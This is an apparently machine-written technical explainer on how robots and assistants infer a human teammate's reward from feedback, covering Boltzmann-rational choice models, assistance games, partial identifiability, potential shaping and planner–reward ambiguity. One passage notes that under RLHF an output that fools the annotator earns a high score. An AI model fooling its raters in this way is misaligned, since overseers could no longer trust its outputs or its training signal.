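# Learning a reward from a human teammate's feedback when the human's goals can be only partly inferred

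## What does it mean to learn a reward from a teammate's feedback?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent learns what to aim for by observing people, instead of being given an objective by a programmer. People may rate what the agent does, correct it, stop it or talk to it, and the agent treats each of these acts as evidence about what they want. Engineers use reward learning because most tasks outside games have no score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) add in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that users often understand their own objective only implicitly, which makes it hard to write down. For household robots, coding assistants and partners in building games, the person giving feedback is a teammate working on the same task.

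The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each new state, given the old state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over a course of action, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

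A video game supplies its own reward function in the form of points. In reward learning nobody supplies one, so the agent acts on a *learned reward*, which is its current estimate of the *true reward*. The true reward is the function that would express what the human wants, if such a function exists. Leike and colleagues also separate the learned reward from the policy, with one part of the system learning what to achieve and another learning how. This separation helps with diagnosis because a robot that keeps dropping cups may have a good learned reward and a clumsy policy, or a skilful policy for the wrong reward, and the two faults need different repairs.

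Their approach assumes that for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with the example of a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete even though the coach could not perform at the athlete's level.

### Feedback as a choice among options

A teammate can give feedback as a number (a thumbs-up), a force (a shove) or a sentence ("not over there"). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats all of these as choices that the person makes from a set of options, roughly in line with the true reward. To use this idea, a designer has to specify the set of options, which is often implicit, and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's path but not a shove or a sentence.

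| Feedback | Options open to the person | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Praise or reproach | Praise: what the robot did. Reproach: what the person had expected of it |
| Comparison | Two courses of action on display | The courses themselves |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the corrected point |
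| Stopping | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Off: stay put from now on. Nothing: carry on as planned |
| Language | Every instruction the person could have given | Any course consistent with the words, all equally likely |

Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people praised and punished relative to their expectations, so the entry for ratings does not treat the rating as the reward itself. A reproach after a decent performance may mean only that the person had hoped for better. Stopping the robot is informative because the person could have done nothing. The stop can be read as a comparison between halting and whatever the robot was about to do. With language, the options the person did not choose matter even more. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a speaker who wanted it to stand still would have said that instead.

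The scheme also covers demonstrations, in which the person performs the task and the options are all the ways of performing it. Learning from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. The scheme even covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet between two doors is still pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and a robot that arrives later can infer that it should too.

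*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied how people give feedback when they can say anything. It paired 208 participants in a game where a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. Between rounds, the teacher could type any message. Evaluative remarks such as "Good job" appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "The light-blue squares are high valued" in 34%, and remarks about what the learner should have done in only 6%. The last figure is low partly because the best route in this game was hard to put into words. Still, a learner built to understand only instructions would have missed most of the teachers' feedback.

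People make mistakes, so the link from reward to choice has to be probabilistic. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, which psychologists and economists have long used for human choice. A person with reward function r picks option c from the set C with probability

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), with the sum over every option c′ in C.

Here r(c) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliable the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, they become almost certain to pick the best option. The odds of picking the better of two options over the other are exp(β × the difference in return), so only differences in return matter. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by showing that it is the least committal assumption about a person whose choices fall, on average, within a fixed margin of the best.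 A wider margin gives a smaller β.

Bayes' rule then turns the formula around, from the probability of a choice given a reward to the probability of a reward given a choice:

The probability that a teammate has reward function r, given their feedback c, is P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) × P(r′), where the sum is over every candidate reward function r′.

P(r) is the prior, the agent's belief before the feedback. With many candidate reward functions, the sum becomes too large to compute, so practical systems either approximate it or keep only the reward function that best fits the feedback. That function is now often a neural network.

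### One push in a shared kitchen

Suppose a robot carries cups through a kitchen shared with a human teammate. A short route takes 4 steps along the edge of a counter, and a long route takes 8 steps and avoids the edge. The reward is minus 1 for each step, minus 18 for each spill, and minus w for using the edge. Only the teammate knows w. The robot knows that the floor is dry, so it expects no spills on either route. It assigns probability 1/2 to w = 6, meaning the teammate dislikes having cups carried along the edge, and 1/2 to w = 0, meaning the teammate does not care. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

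| | If w = 6 | If w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the short route | −10 | −4 |
| Return of the long route | −8 | −8 |
| Probability that the teammate chooses the long route | 0.881 | 0.018 |

At first the robot has reason to take the short route, because its average estimate of w is 3, which gives an expected return of −7 for the short route and −8 for the long one. The teammate then physically moves the robot to the long route. If w is 6, the long route is better by 2, and the probability of this correction is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881. If w is 0, the long route is worse by 4, and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(4)) = 0.018. With equal priors, the correction raises the probability that w = 6 from 50% to 0.881/(0.881 + 0.018), or 98%.

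The robot's behaviour changes with its belief. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot that will receive no further feedback does best by maximising the average of the candidate rewards, each weighted by the probability the robot assigns to it. In the kitchen, the average w is now 5.88, which gives the short route an expected return of −9.88, so the robot takes the long route from then on.

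Much of this confidence comes from β. If the robot had assumed a much less reliable teammate, with β = 0.1, the same push would have raised the probability of w = 6 only to 58%. The robot can also learn from inaction. If the teammate had watched it set off along the edge and done nothing, the formula would have lowered the probability of w = 6 to 11%.

If pieces of feedback are independent of each other given the reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. A second push would raise its confidence above 99.9%. But if both pushes came from the same mistake, such as the teammate's false belief that the floor is wet, the robot would be counting that mistake twice.

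### Teammates and outside raters

An assistance game is a formal model of two players who work towards one goal that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for the human H and another for the robot R, dynamics that depend on both players' actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a probability distribution over starting states and parameters, and a discount factor. Chance draws the first state and a parameter θ from the starting distribution. The human sees θ. The robot knows the distribution but does not see θ, which stays the same throughout. At every step both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The value of a pair of policies is the expected return

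J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)],

and an optimal pair makes J as large as possible. In the kitchen θ is simply w, and the push is one of the teammate's possible actions.

The robot's aim, to obtain what the human values, is fixed from the start, and feedback only improves its estimate of what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself. They also show that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot can discard the rest of its history.

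In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat assistants, outside annotators judge the system's outputs, a reward model learns from their judgements, and the system trains to score well on that model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the assistance game, where the human is another agent in the same environment. A teammate has their own work to do, spends time on corrections, reveals something about the goal through ordinary actions, and lives with the result. Because both players receive the same reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the objective doesn't explicitly reward either activity. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had an assistant infer a hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment and so could not represent an incentive to teach.

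Laidlaw and colleagues see another advantage in assistance games. Under RLHF, an output that fools the annotator earns a high score, but in an assistance game the payoff depends on θ itself, so fooling the human earns nothing. This argument is sound for the game as defined, but a robot in a real kitchen never observes θ. It can only estimate θ using a *human model*, its assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce feedback, so the protection depends on how accurate that model is.

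### Why a goal may be only partly inferable

The simplest obstacle is feedback that fits more than one goal. If the short route in the kitchen also passes the stove, the person's choice between the two routes can't distinguish a dislike of the edge from a dislike of the stove. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a similar case in which a person and a robot build one of two block shapes and only the person knows which. Both shapes begin with a single block on the ground, so when the person places it, the robot's belief about the intended shape doesn't change, however rational the person is. A different kind of feedback sometimes removes the ambiguity, but in some cases nothing the person could do would remove it.

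A different failure arises when the robot's model of the human is wrong, or *misspecified*. The feedback may then point clearly to a false answer. Even a mistake about which options the teammate had can distort the inference. Suppose the kitchen had a middle route of 5 steps that avoided the edge, and the teammate knew about it. A teammate with w = 6 should then have preferred the middle route, so the push towards the long one is hard to explain under either hypothesis. The correct posterior for w = 6 is 78%, but a robot unaware of the middle route would still compute 98%.

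Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in the video game Minecraft and compared how well several models predicted the builders' next actions. One model was trained by reinforcement learning on the goal itself, with a setting that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 12.2 for people building alone, against 1.9 for the best model trained to imitate recorded play. The reinforcement learning model also built much too fast, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, while the human participants finished 25%. Five builders in one game are too few to show how people behave in general, but the gap is too wide to treat the Boltzmann formula as a safe default. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a misspecified human model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

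The human may also have no settled goal to infer. Someone rearranging a desk often finds out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such a person as a player facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the human asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the human sees the payout while the robot sees only the requests. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a later review of this work, describes the set-up as "probably the simplest version of an assistance game" in which the human is still learning.

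If the human already knows the payouts and only occasionally makes mistakes, the robot can play the machine that the human requests most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly when the human is still learning. For example, one machine may have a known payout and another an unknown payout that is higher on average. After a few unlucky tries, the human gives up on the better machine and keeps asking for the known one. The robot treats these requests as a stable preference and complies, so nobody plays the better machine again and the loss continues in every round. A robot that allowed for the human's learning would sometimes try the neglected machine. The usual model, which treats feedback as a noisy signal of a fixed goal, does not account for this kind of help.

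Preferences can also change outright. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preference to differ from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance when the sequence can adapt during play.

### Systems that revise their reward while in use

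Many systems learn a reward once, before release, but the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained keeps revising its estimate as it works. It helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which it predicts from the whole history of play. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke a single block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The learners that Sumers and colleagues paired with live teachers revised their estimates after every round of messages, and some robots infer a new reward from each physical correction. Leike and colleagues propose training the reward model and the agent at the same time, with feedback from the user. A chat assistant trained by RLHF, by contrast,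 has usually learned from annotators before anyone uses it, and its conversations don't change the learned reward unless the developer trains it again on users' reactions.

Such revision moves control from the designer to the user. Jeon and colleagues consider that reasonable for a home robot, but they suggest that designers of an autonomous car may need to fix certain constraints in advance that passenger feedback could not remove.

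## Can unlimited, error-free feedback settle what the teammate wants?

Unlimited, error-free feedback usually cannot settle what the teammate wants. Even if a robot could watch its teammate forever, and the teammate gave feedback exactly as the robot's human model assumes, several reward functions would normally still fit everything the robot saw, so the reward would be only partly identifiable. This often does no harm while the world stays as it was during learning, because these reward functions then recommend the same behaviour, but they can recommend very different behaviour when the world changes. A robot that doesn't know in advance how its teammate turns goals into actions also can't tell from behaviour alone whether the teammate is pursuing an outcome or trying to avoid it.

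*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every state, the policy's action must lead on average to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. A state's worth is the expected return from there under the policy. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy, since all states are then worth the same. So an observer who assumes only that the person acts optimally cannot rule out that the person cares about nothing.

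### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain with an unlimited supply of each of many kinds of data. They describe this ambiguity as the set of changes to a reward function that would leave the data the same.

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the order of all options as it was. A learner that knows β can still infer the scale from Boltzmann-rational choices, because the teammate makes fewer mistakes when the difference in return is larger. A learner that doesn't know β can't determine the scale, since doubling the reward and halving β gives the same choice probabilities.

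Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state, a the action and s′ the new state. The agent receives an advance when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole course of action these payments cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping therefore never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any further change, apart from scale, may make a worse policy look optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

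Skalse and colleagues add redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average the same. This matters when the result is uncertain. Suppose one trip in ten along the kitchen counter ends in a spill. A reward of −18 for a spill and 0 for a clean trip averages −1.8 per trip. A reward of +18 for a spill and −4 for a clean trip has the same average, since 0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.8. A teammate who has to choose a route before knowing whether the cup will spill behaves identically under both rewards, although the first penalizes spills and the second rewards them.

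| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β | Potential shaping, and redistribution over next states |
| The exact return of every complete course of action | Shaping with zero potential at the starting states, and rewards for steps that the agent can never reach |
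| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete courses | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Choices between lotteries over complete courses | Scale, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the rewards |

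Comparisons of fragments leave little ambiguity about the reward because a fragment can be a single step, which the person can compare with doing nothing. If they prefer the step with probability P, its reward is (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P)). This result assumes unlimited data, and estimating P accurately enough can take many thousands of answers. With β = 1, a learner could distinguish a reward of 9 from a reward of 10 only by noticing that the person errs about once in 8,100 answers rather than once in 22,000.

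The table also shows that mistakes can be informative. A person who never errs reveals only the order of the options, while a Boltzmann-rational person's error rate reveals how far apart the options are in value. Suppose a teammate who doesn't mind the edge ranks a clean trip along the short route first, the long route second, and a short trip with a spill last. This ranking is the same whether the penalty for a spill is 18 or 180. But if one in ten short trips ends in a spill, the short route's expected return is −5.8 with the smaller penalty and −22 with the larger one, against −8 for the long route, so a robot that knows only the ranking can't tell which route to choose. It would have to ask about risk, for example whether the teammate prefers the long route to a one-in-ten chance of a spill. The lotteries in the table are answers to such questions.

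Skalse and colleagues find that, except with error-free comparisons, the ambiguity is harmless in most of these cases if the agent only has to find an optimal policy for the environment it learned in. Any reward consistent with the feedback is then good enough, because it shares an optimal policy with the true reward. Combining two sources of feedback helps only if each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, and in a single environment most sources leave similar ambiguities. For example, unlimited Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete courses of action already provide all the information about the reward that a Boltzmann-rational person's demonstrations in the same environment would.

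### A reward that fails at a locked door

An equivalent reward can become a wrong one, as a small example shows. The action "go" takes an agent from the start to a doorway, and a second "go" takes it through to a goal worth 10. The action "round" takes it from the start to the goal in one step, by a detour, for a net reward of 8. With a discount of 0.9, going through the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it beats the detour's 8.

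If the doorway has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0, the reward for the first "go" rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for the second falls by 10.

| | True reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" at the start | 0 | 9 |
| "Go" at the doorway | 10 | 0 |
| "Round" at the start | 8 | 8 |
| Return of going through the door | 9 | 9 |
| Return of going round | 8 | 8 |

No demonstration in this world distinguishes the two rewards, and neither does any comparison of complete routes. Even if the teammate gave the exact return of each route, the two rewards would remain indistinguishable. A question about part of a route would distinguish them. If asked whether the first step is worth anything by itself, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would say yes half the time under the true reward and almost always under the other.

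Suppose the agent has learned the equivalent reward as a function of state and action, as in the table. Then someone locks the door, so choosing "go" at the start leaves the agent where it is. Under the learned reward, each push still gives 9, so pushing forever is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90. The detour is worth only 8, so the agent pushes at the locked door forever and receives no true reward.

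The agent was given the reward of 9 ahead of reaching the doorway, and in the changed world it collects that reward without getting there, so the rewards no longer cancel. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs in hand-written reward shaping to bonuses of this type, which are not differences in potential.

Making the shaping bonus depend on the next state as well removes the error. The bonus for "go" at the start becomes 0.9 × Φ(next state) − Φ(start), which is 9 if the agent arrives at the doorway and 0 if it stays at the start. Pushing at the locked door therefore earns no bonus, and the agent goes round. The cancellation works in any world because the bonus depends on where the agent ends up.

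This is only a partial solution. In the world where the agent learned, "go" never failed, so the data contain no evidence about a "go" that leaves the agent at the start. A learner whose reward depends on the next state could therefore assign any value to that outcome. It generalises correctly only if its error is pure potential shaping, which the data do not guarantee.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the data don't rule out redistributing reward over next states. Then for any choice of expected rewards in the new world for the state-action pairs whose results have changed, some reward function produces all of them and still fits the old data perfectly. The kitchen reward function that rewards spills is an example. If the spill rate rises from one in ten to one in two, the true expected penalty for spills rises to 9 per trip, but this function gives the trip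 an expected bonus of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 4 = 7.

The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If a designer restricts rewards to state and action, redistribution is no longer possible. But in a world without chance, state and action determine the next state, so every potential shaping can still be written as a reward on state and action. This caused the problem with the locked door.

### Rewards that carry over to a changed world

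The harm also depends on which of the equivalent rewards the learner finds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that one of them is always easy to construct, namely the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. This reward exactly reproduces the behaviour of a noisily rational person. As long as the dynamics and the discount stay fixed, it also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, so one can compare them without knowing the true reward.

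With β = 1, the person in the door example goes for the door 73% of the time. The logarithmic reward is then −0.31 for "go" at the start, −1.31 for "round" and 0 for "go" at the doorway. When the door is locked, endless pushing earns a total of −3.1 and the detour earns −1.31, so an agent with this reward goes round. This is luck, because the data support its reward no better than the one that leads to endless pushing.

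The paper's remedy is to fix part of the reward in advance. A designer might set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state, or fix the average reward of the actions available in each state. Only one reward in the class then satisfies the condition, and the paper gives a way to compute it. But the designer has to choose the condition from knowledge of the task. If doing nothing is set to zero but actually has a negative reward for the teammate, the computation returns a unique reward that is wrong.

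Another restriction is to let the reward depend on the state alone. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that if the true reward has this form and the dynamics meet a technical condition, a learned state-only reward that yields an optimal policy in one world does so in every world. *f-IRL* (2020) builds on this result and calls such rewards "disentangled" from the dynamics. The 2017 paper also states the converse, that a reward which is right under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, because shaping that depends on the next state is also safe under all dynamics. The restriction also rules out some things the teammate might want. In the door example, reaching the goal is worth 10 through the door and 8 by the detour, and a reward that depends only on the goal state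 can't express the difference.

The third remedy is to collect evidence in more than one environment. When the door is locked, the teammate will usually go round, which rules out the reward function that gives 9 for every push. Earlier work showed that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which dynamics a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or mass, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

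Their learner first cycles through the available dynamics until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then requests each demonstration under the dynamics where it expects to learn most about the parts of the reward that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. The loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, even under the least favourable of the available dynamics. This rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

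For worlds outside the available set, the guarantee includes a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. A robot that has seen open doors and locked doors may still have learned nothing about a door that somebody is holding shut. The analysis also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally with a known level of noise. If the noise level is wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. So the method resolves ambiguity about the reward by assuming how the expert's behaviour depends on it.

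### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. Applying p to R produces the observed behaviour. To help the learner as much as possible, they suppose that it already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation can teach it nothing. It must then work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

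Any reward function is compatible with the policy, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Some of these pairs have a simple structure. Here they are for the teammate who pushes the robot off the short route.

| Planner | Reward | What the push would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picks good options, with some mistakes | Using the edge is bad | The teammate dislikes having cups carried along the edge |
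| The same planner reversed, so that it picks bad options | The same reward with its sign reversed | The teammate would love to see cups carried along the edge and reliably acts against this wish |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The teammate wants nothing and just pushes |
| Takes whatever pays most at this moment | 1 for whatever the teammate in fact does, 0 for anything else | The teammate wants to perform exactly these movements |

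The Boltzmann formula already allows the reversed pair, because its probabilities depend only on β × r(c), which stays the same if both β and r change sign. A robot that considered negative values of β as likely as positive ones would treat the push as equally good evidence for both readings. Designers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that is almost certainly right but does not come from observing the teammate.

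Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't help a learner reject the hypothesis that people act against all their wishes, even though that hypothesis seems needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Suppose the shortest explanation of the behaviour is some planner and some reward. Running this planner on this reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a small addition to become a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into a planner that always outputs it, and pairing this new planner with a zero reward gives another explanation of nearly the same length. The new planner can contain the real planner and the real reward as a subroutine, so any regularity they capture also shortens its program. The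 reversed pair requires even less extra code, since it needs only two changes of sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that the behaviour lacks. Their example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct decomposition would have to specify how much of each person's offer came from anchoring and how much from desire, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

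This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The rest assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description. Neither limitation makes Occam's razor sufficient. Even if the correct pair were as simple as its rivals, the learner could not use simplicity to choose between them. In the worst case, acting on the wrong choice leads to at least half of the largest possible regret.

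Preferring the simplest explanation does work when the planner is fixed beforehand. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) assumes a noisily rational planner and allows the reward to change over time. It describes every reward sequence that fits the observed policy, then uses an efficient, exact algorithm to find the one with the fewest changes. The paper explicitly appeals to Occam's razor, but applies it only to rewards for one planner, so it does not have to compare a teammate who dislikes the edge with one who loves it but acts against that preference.

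### Can extra assumptions settle it?

Varying the environment does not distinguish the reversed pair, although it deals well with potential shaping. A person who always picks what their reversed reward ranks worst behaves exactly like an ordinary person with the ordinary reward, whether the door is open or locked. Villin and colleagues can identify a transferable reward because they assume an expert who pursues it.

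Asking the teammate doesn't solve the problem either. Speech is a kind of behavior, so a planner covers it too. A teammate who always acted against their own goals would say "keep the cups away from the edge" while wanting the opposite. To take the words at face value, the robot needs a rule that links what people say to what they want, and it can't learn that rule by observing more speech.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody could deduce from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. Some of the necessary assumptions are very weak. Requiring β to be positive, for example, eliminates the reversed teammate. That requirement doesn't determine how much of a particular choice was a mistake, and a stronger assumption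 about that carries more risk of misspecifying the human model.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate assumption. It requires a declared upper bound ε on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best, but no model of how people make mistakes. Each demonstration rules out every reward under which the behaviour would fall short of the best by more than ε. The remaining rewards form the *feasible reward set*, and the set for several demonstrators is the overlap of their individual sets.

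Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if no demonstrator is near optimal, as long as their shortcomings are varied enough to expose each wrong reward. A new demonstrator is sure to narrow the set if ε is smaller than the share of time they spend on situation-action pairs that nobody has shown before, divided by the number of pairs already shown. If the earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on new pairs, ε must be below 0.004 to meet this condition. The threshold is so small partly because the method makes all rewards add up to 1, but applying it still requires a precise estimate of how good the new demonstrator is.

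A small bound excludes the reversed reward, under which good behaviour would be close to the worst possible. It doesn't exclude a reward that is the same for everything, since all behaviour is then optimal, and Kim and colleagues need additional criteria to avoid selecting one. The bounds are normative assumptions. Bounds that are too loose leave a large set of possible rewards, while a bound that is too tight for a careless demonstrator may exclude the true reward, and more demonstrations will not restore it.

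People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. For example, someone who sees the teammate push the robot away from the edge doesn't seriously consider that the teammate is perversely acting against their own goals. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. A machine could adopt these assumptions to supply the ones it is missing.

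People agree enough to settle the kitchen example, but they agree less on finer questions. The paper cites research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other experiments, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions can therefore rule out absurd decompositions but still leave several plausible ones. When a teammate gives up on a new tool after two bad tries, one colleague may see a preference and another a mistake, and they may not be able to tell who is right even if they know everything about the teammate's behaviour.

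### When there is no complete reward to find

All of these results assume that a true reward exists and that the difficulty is finding it. Armstrong has also disputed this. In his view, people hold partial preferences, which are clear within a limited picture of a situation and absent or confused outside it. When people say what they want, they simplify the picture they have in mind at the time. A complete reward function would have to be assembled from these partial preferences, and different methods of assembling them would produce different functions.

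How an assistant should treat a person's answer depends on whether it assumes that people know their own reward function. Suppose someone says that what they really want is money and, when asked whether they are sure, says yes. An assistant that makes this assumption starts maximising money. One that regards the answer as partial goes on to describe cases in which money doesn't bring what usually accompanies it, asking, for example, whether the person would still want a fortune if they could buy nothing with it and everyone despised them.

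The example is a weaker argument against a true reward than it seems. A careful learner that assumed a true reward exists could ask the same questions, as long as it treated the answer "money" as imperfect evidence. The disaster comes from trusting a single answer too much, which is an error in the learner's model of the human.

The findings on anchoring are stronger evidence for partial preferences. If an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and the order of questions changes the values they report, there may be no fixed amount for the learner to recover. The claim that a fixed amount exists but is hidden by bias assumes a particular planner, and by the decomposition argument, behaviour cannot confirm that assumption.

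Choices can show whether a teammate has no preference between two options or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a teammate picks at random between two ways of arranging the shelves, A and B. Under the Boltzmann formula, a 50% split means that A and B have exactly equal return. Now suppose A is improved slightly, by an amount worth 1, with β = 1. A person who was exactly indifferent should choose the improved A over B 73% of the time. If the choices stay at 50%, but the same person prefers the improved A to the original A 73% of the time, no reward function fits all three results. It would have to give both versions of A the same value as B, and also give them values that differ by 1.

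If the teammate has no view about A and B, a learner that looks for a single best-fitting reward will still return one, and how that reward ranks A and B will depend on details of the fit. The lottery result in the table doesn't account for missing preferences either, because its axioms assume that a person can rank any two options. More questions won't reveal a view the teammate doesn't have, but they may prompt the teammate to form one, like the person who rearranges a desk to find out what they like. The robot can also keep every reward that agrees with the preferences the teammate does have, act freely where all of those rewards favor the same action, and leave the shelves to the teammate where they don't.

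## How do mistaken beliefs, hidden facts and intermediate aims get into the learned reward?

A robot that learns from feedback usually relies on a model of the human in which only the reward can vary. If a teammate acts for a reason that the model leaves out, such as a false belief about the floor, the robot changes its estimate of the reward to fit the feedback. This error can make the robot almost certain of a wrong reward, whereas ambiguous feedback at least leaves the true reward among the candidates.

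### A teammate who thinks the floor is wet

In the kitchen, the short route takes 4 steps along the edge of the counter, the long route takes 8, and a spill lowers the return by 18. Suppose the teammate doesn't mind the edge, so w = 0, but wrongly thinks that the floor is wet and that one trip in three along the edge ends in a spill. The teammate then expects to lose 18/3 = 6 on the short route in addition to its 4 steps, for a return of −10, against −8 for the long route. A teammate who knows the floor is dry and has w = 6 would expect the same two returns, so both push the robot to the long route with probability 0.881.

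The robot knows the floor is dry and assumes the teammate knows too. On that assumption, a teammate with w = 0 would push with probability only 0.018, so each push multiplies the odds in favour of w = 6 by 49. Starting from even odds, the robot reaches 49 to 1 after one correction and about 280 million to 1 after five. It takes the long route from then on and wastes 4 steps on every trip.

More data strengthens the error. Even counting the trips along the edge that the teammate lets pass, the learner's odds that the teammate dislikes the edge typically grow by a factor of about 24 per trip, just as they would if the dislike were real. Extra data averages out random slips but not a false belief, which pushes every piece of feedback in the same direction.

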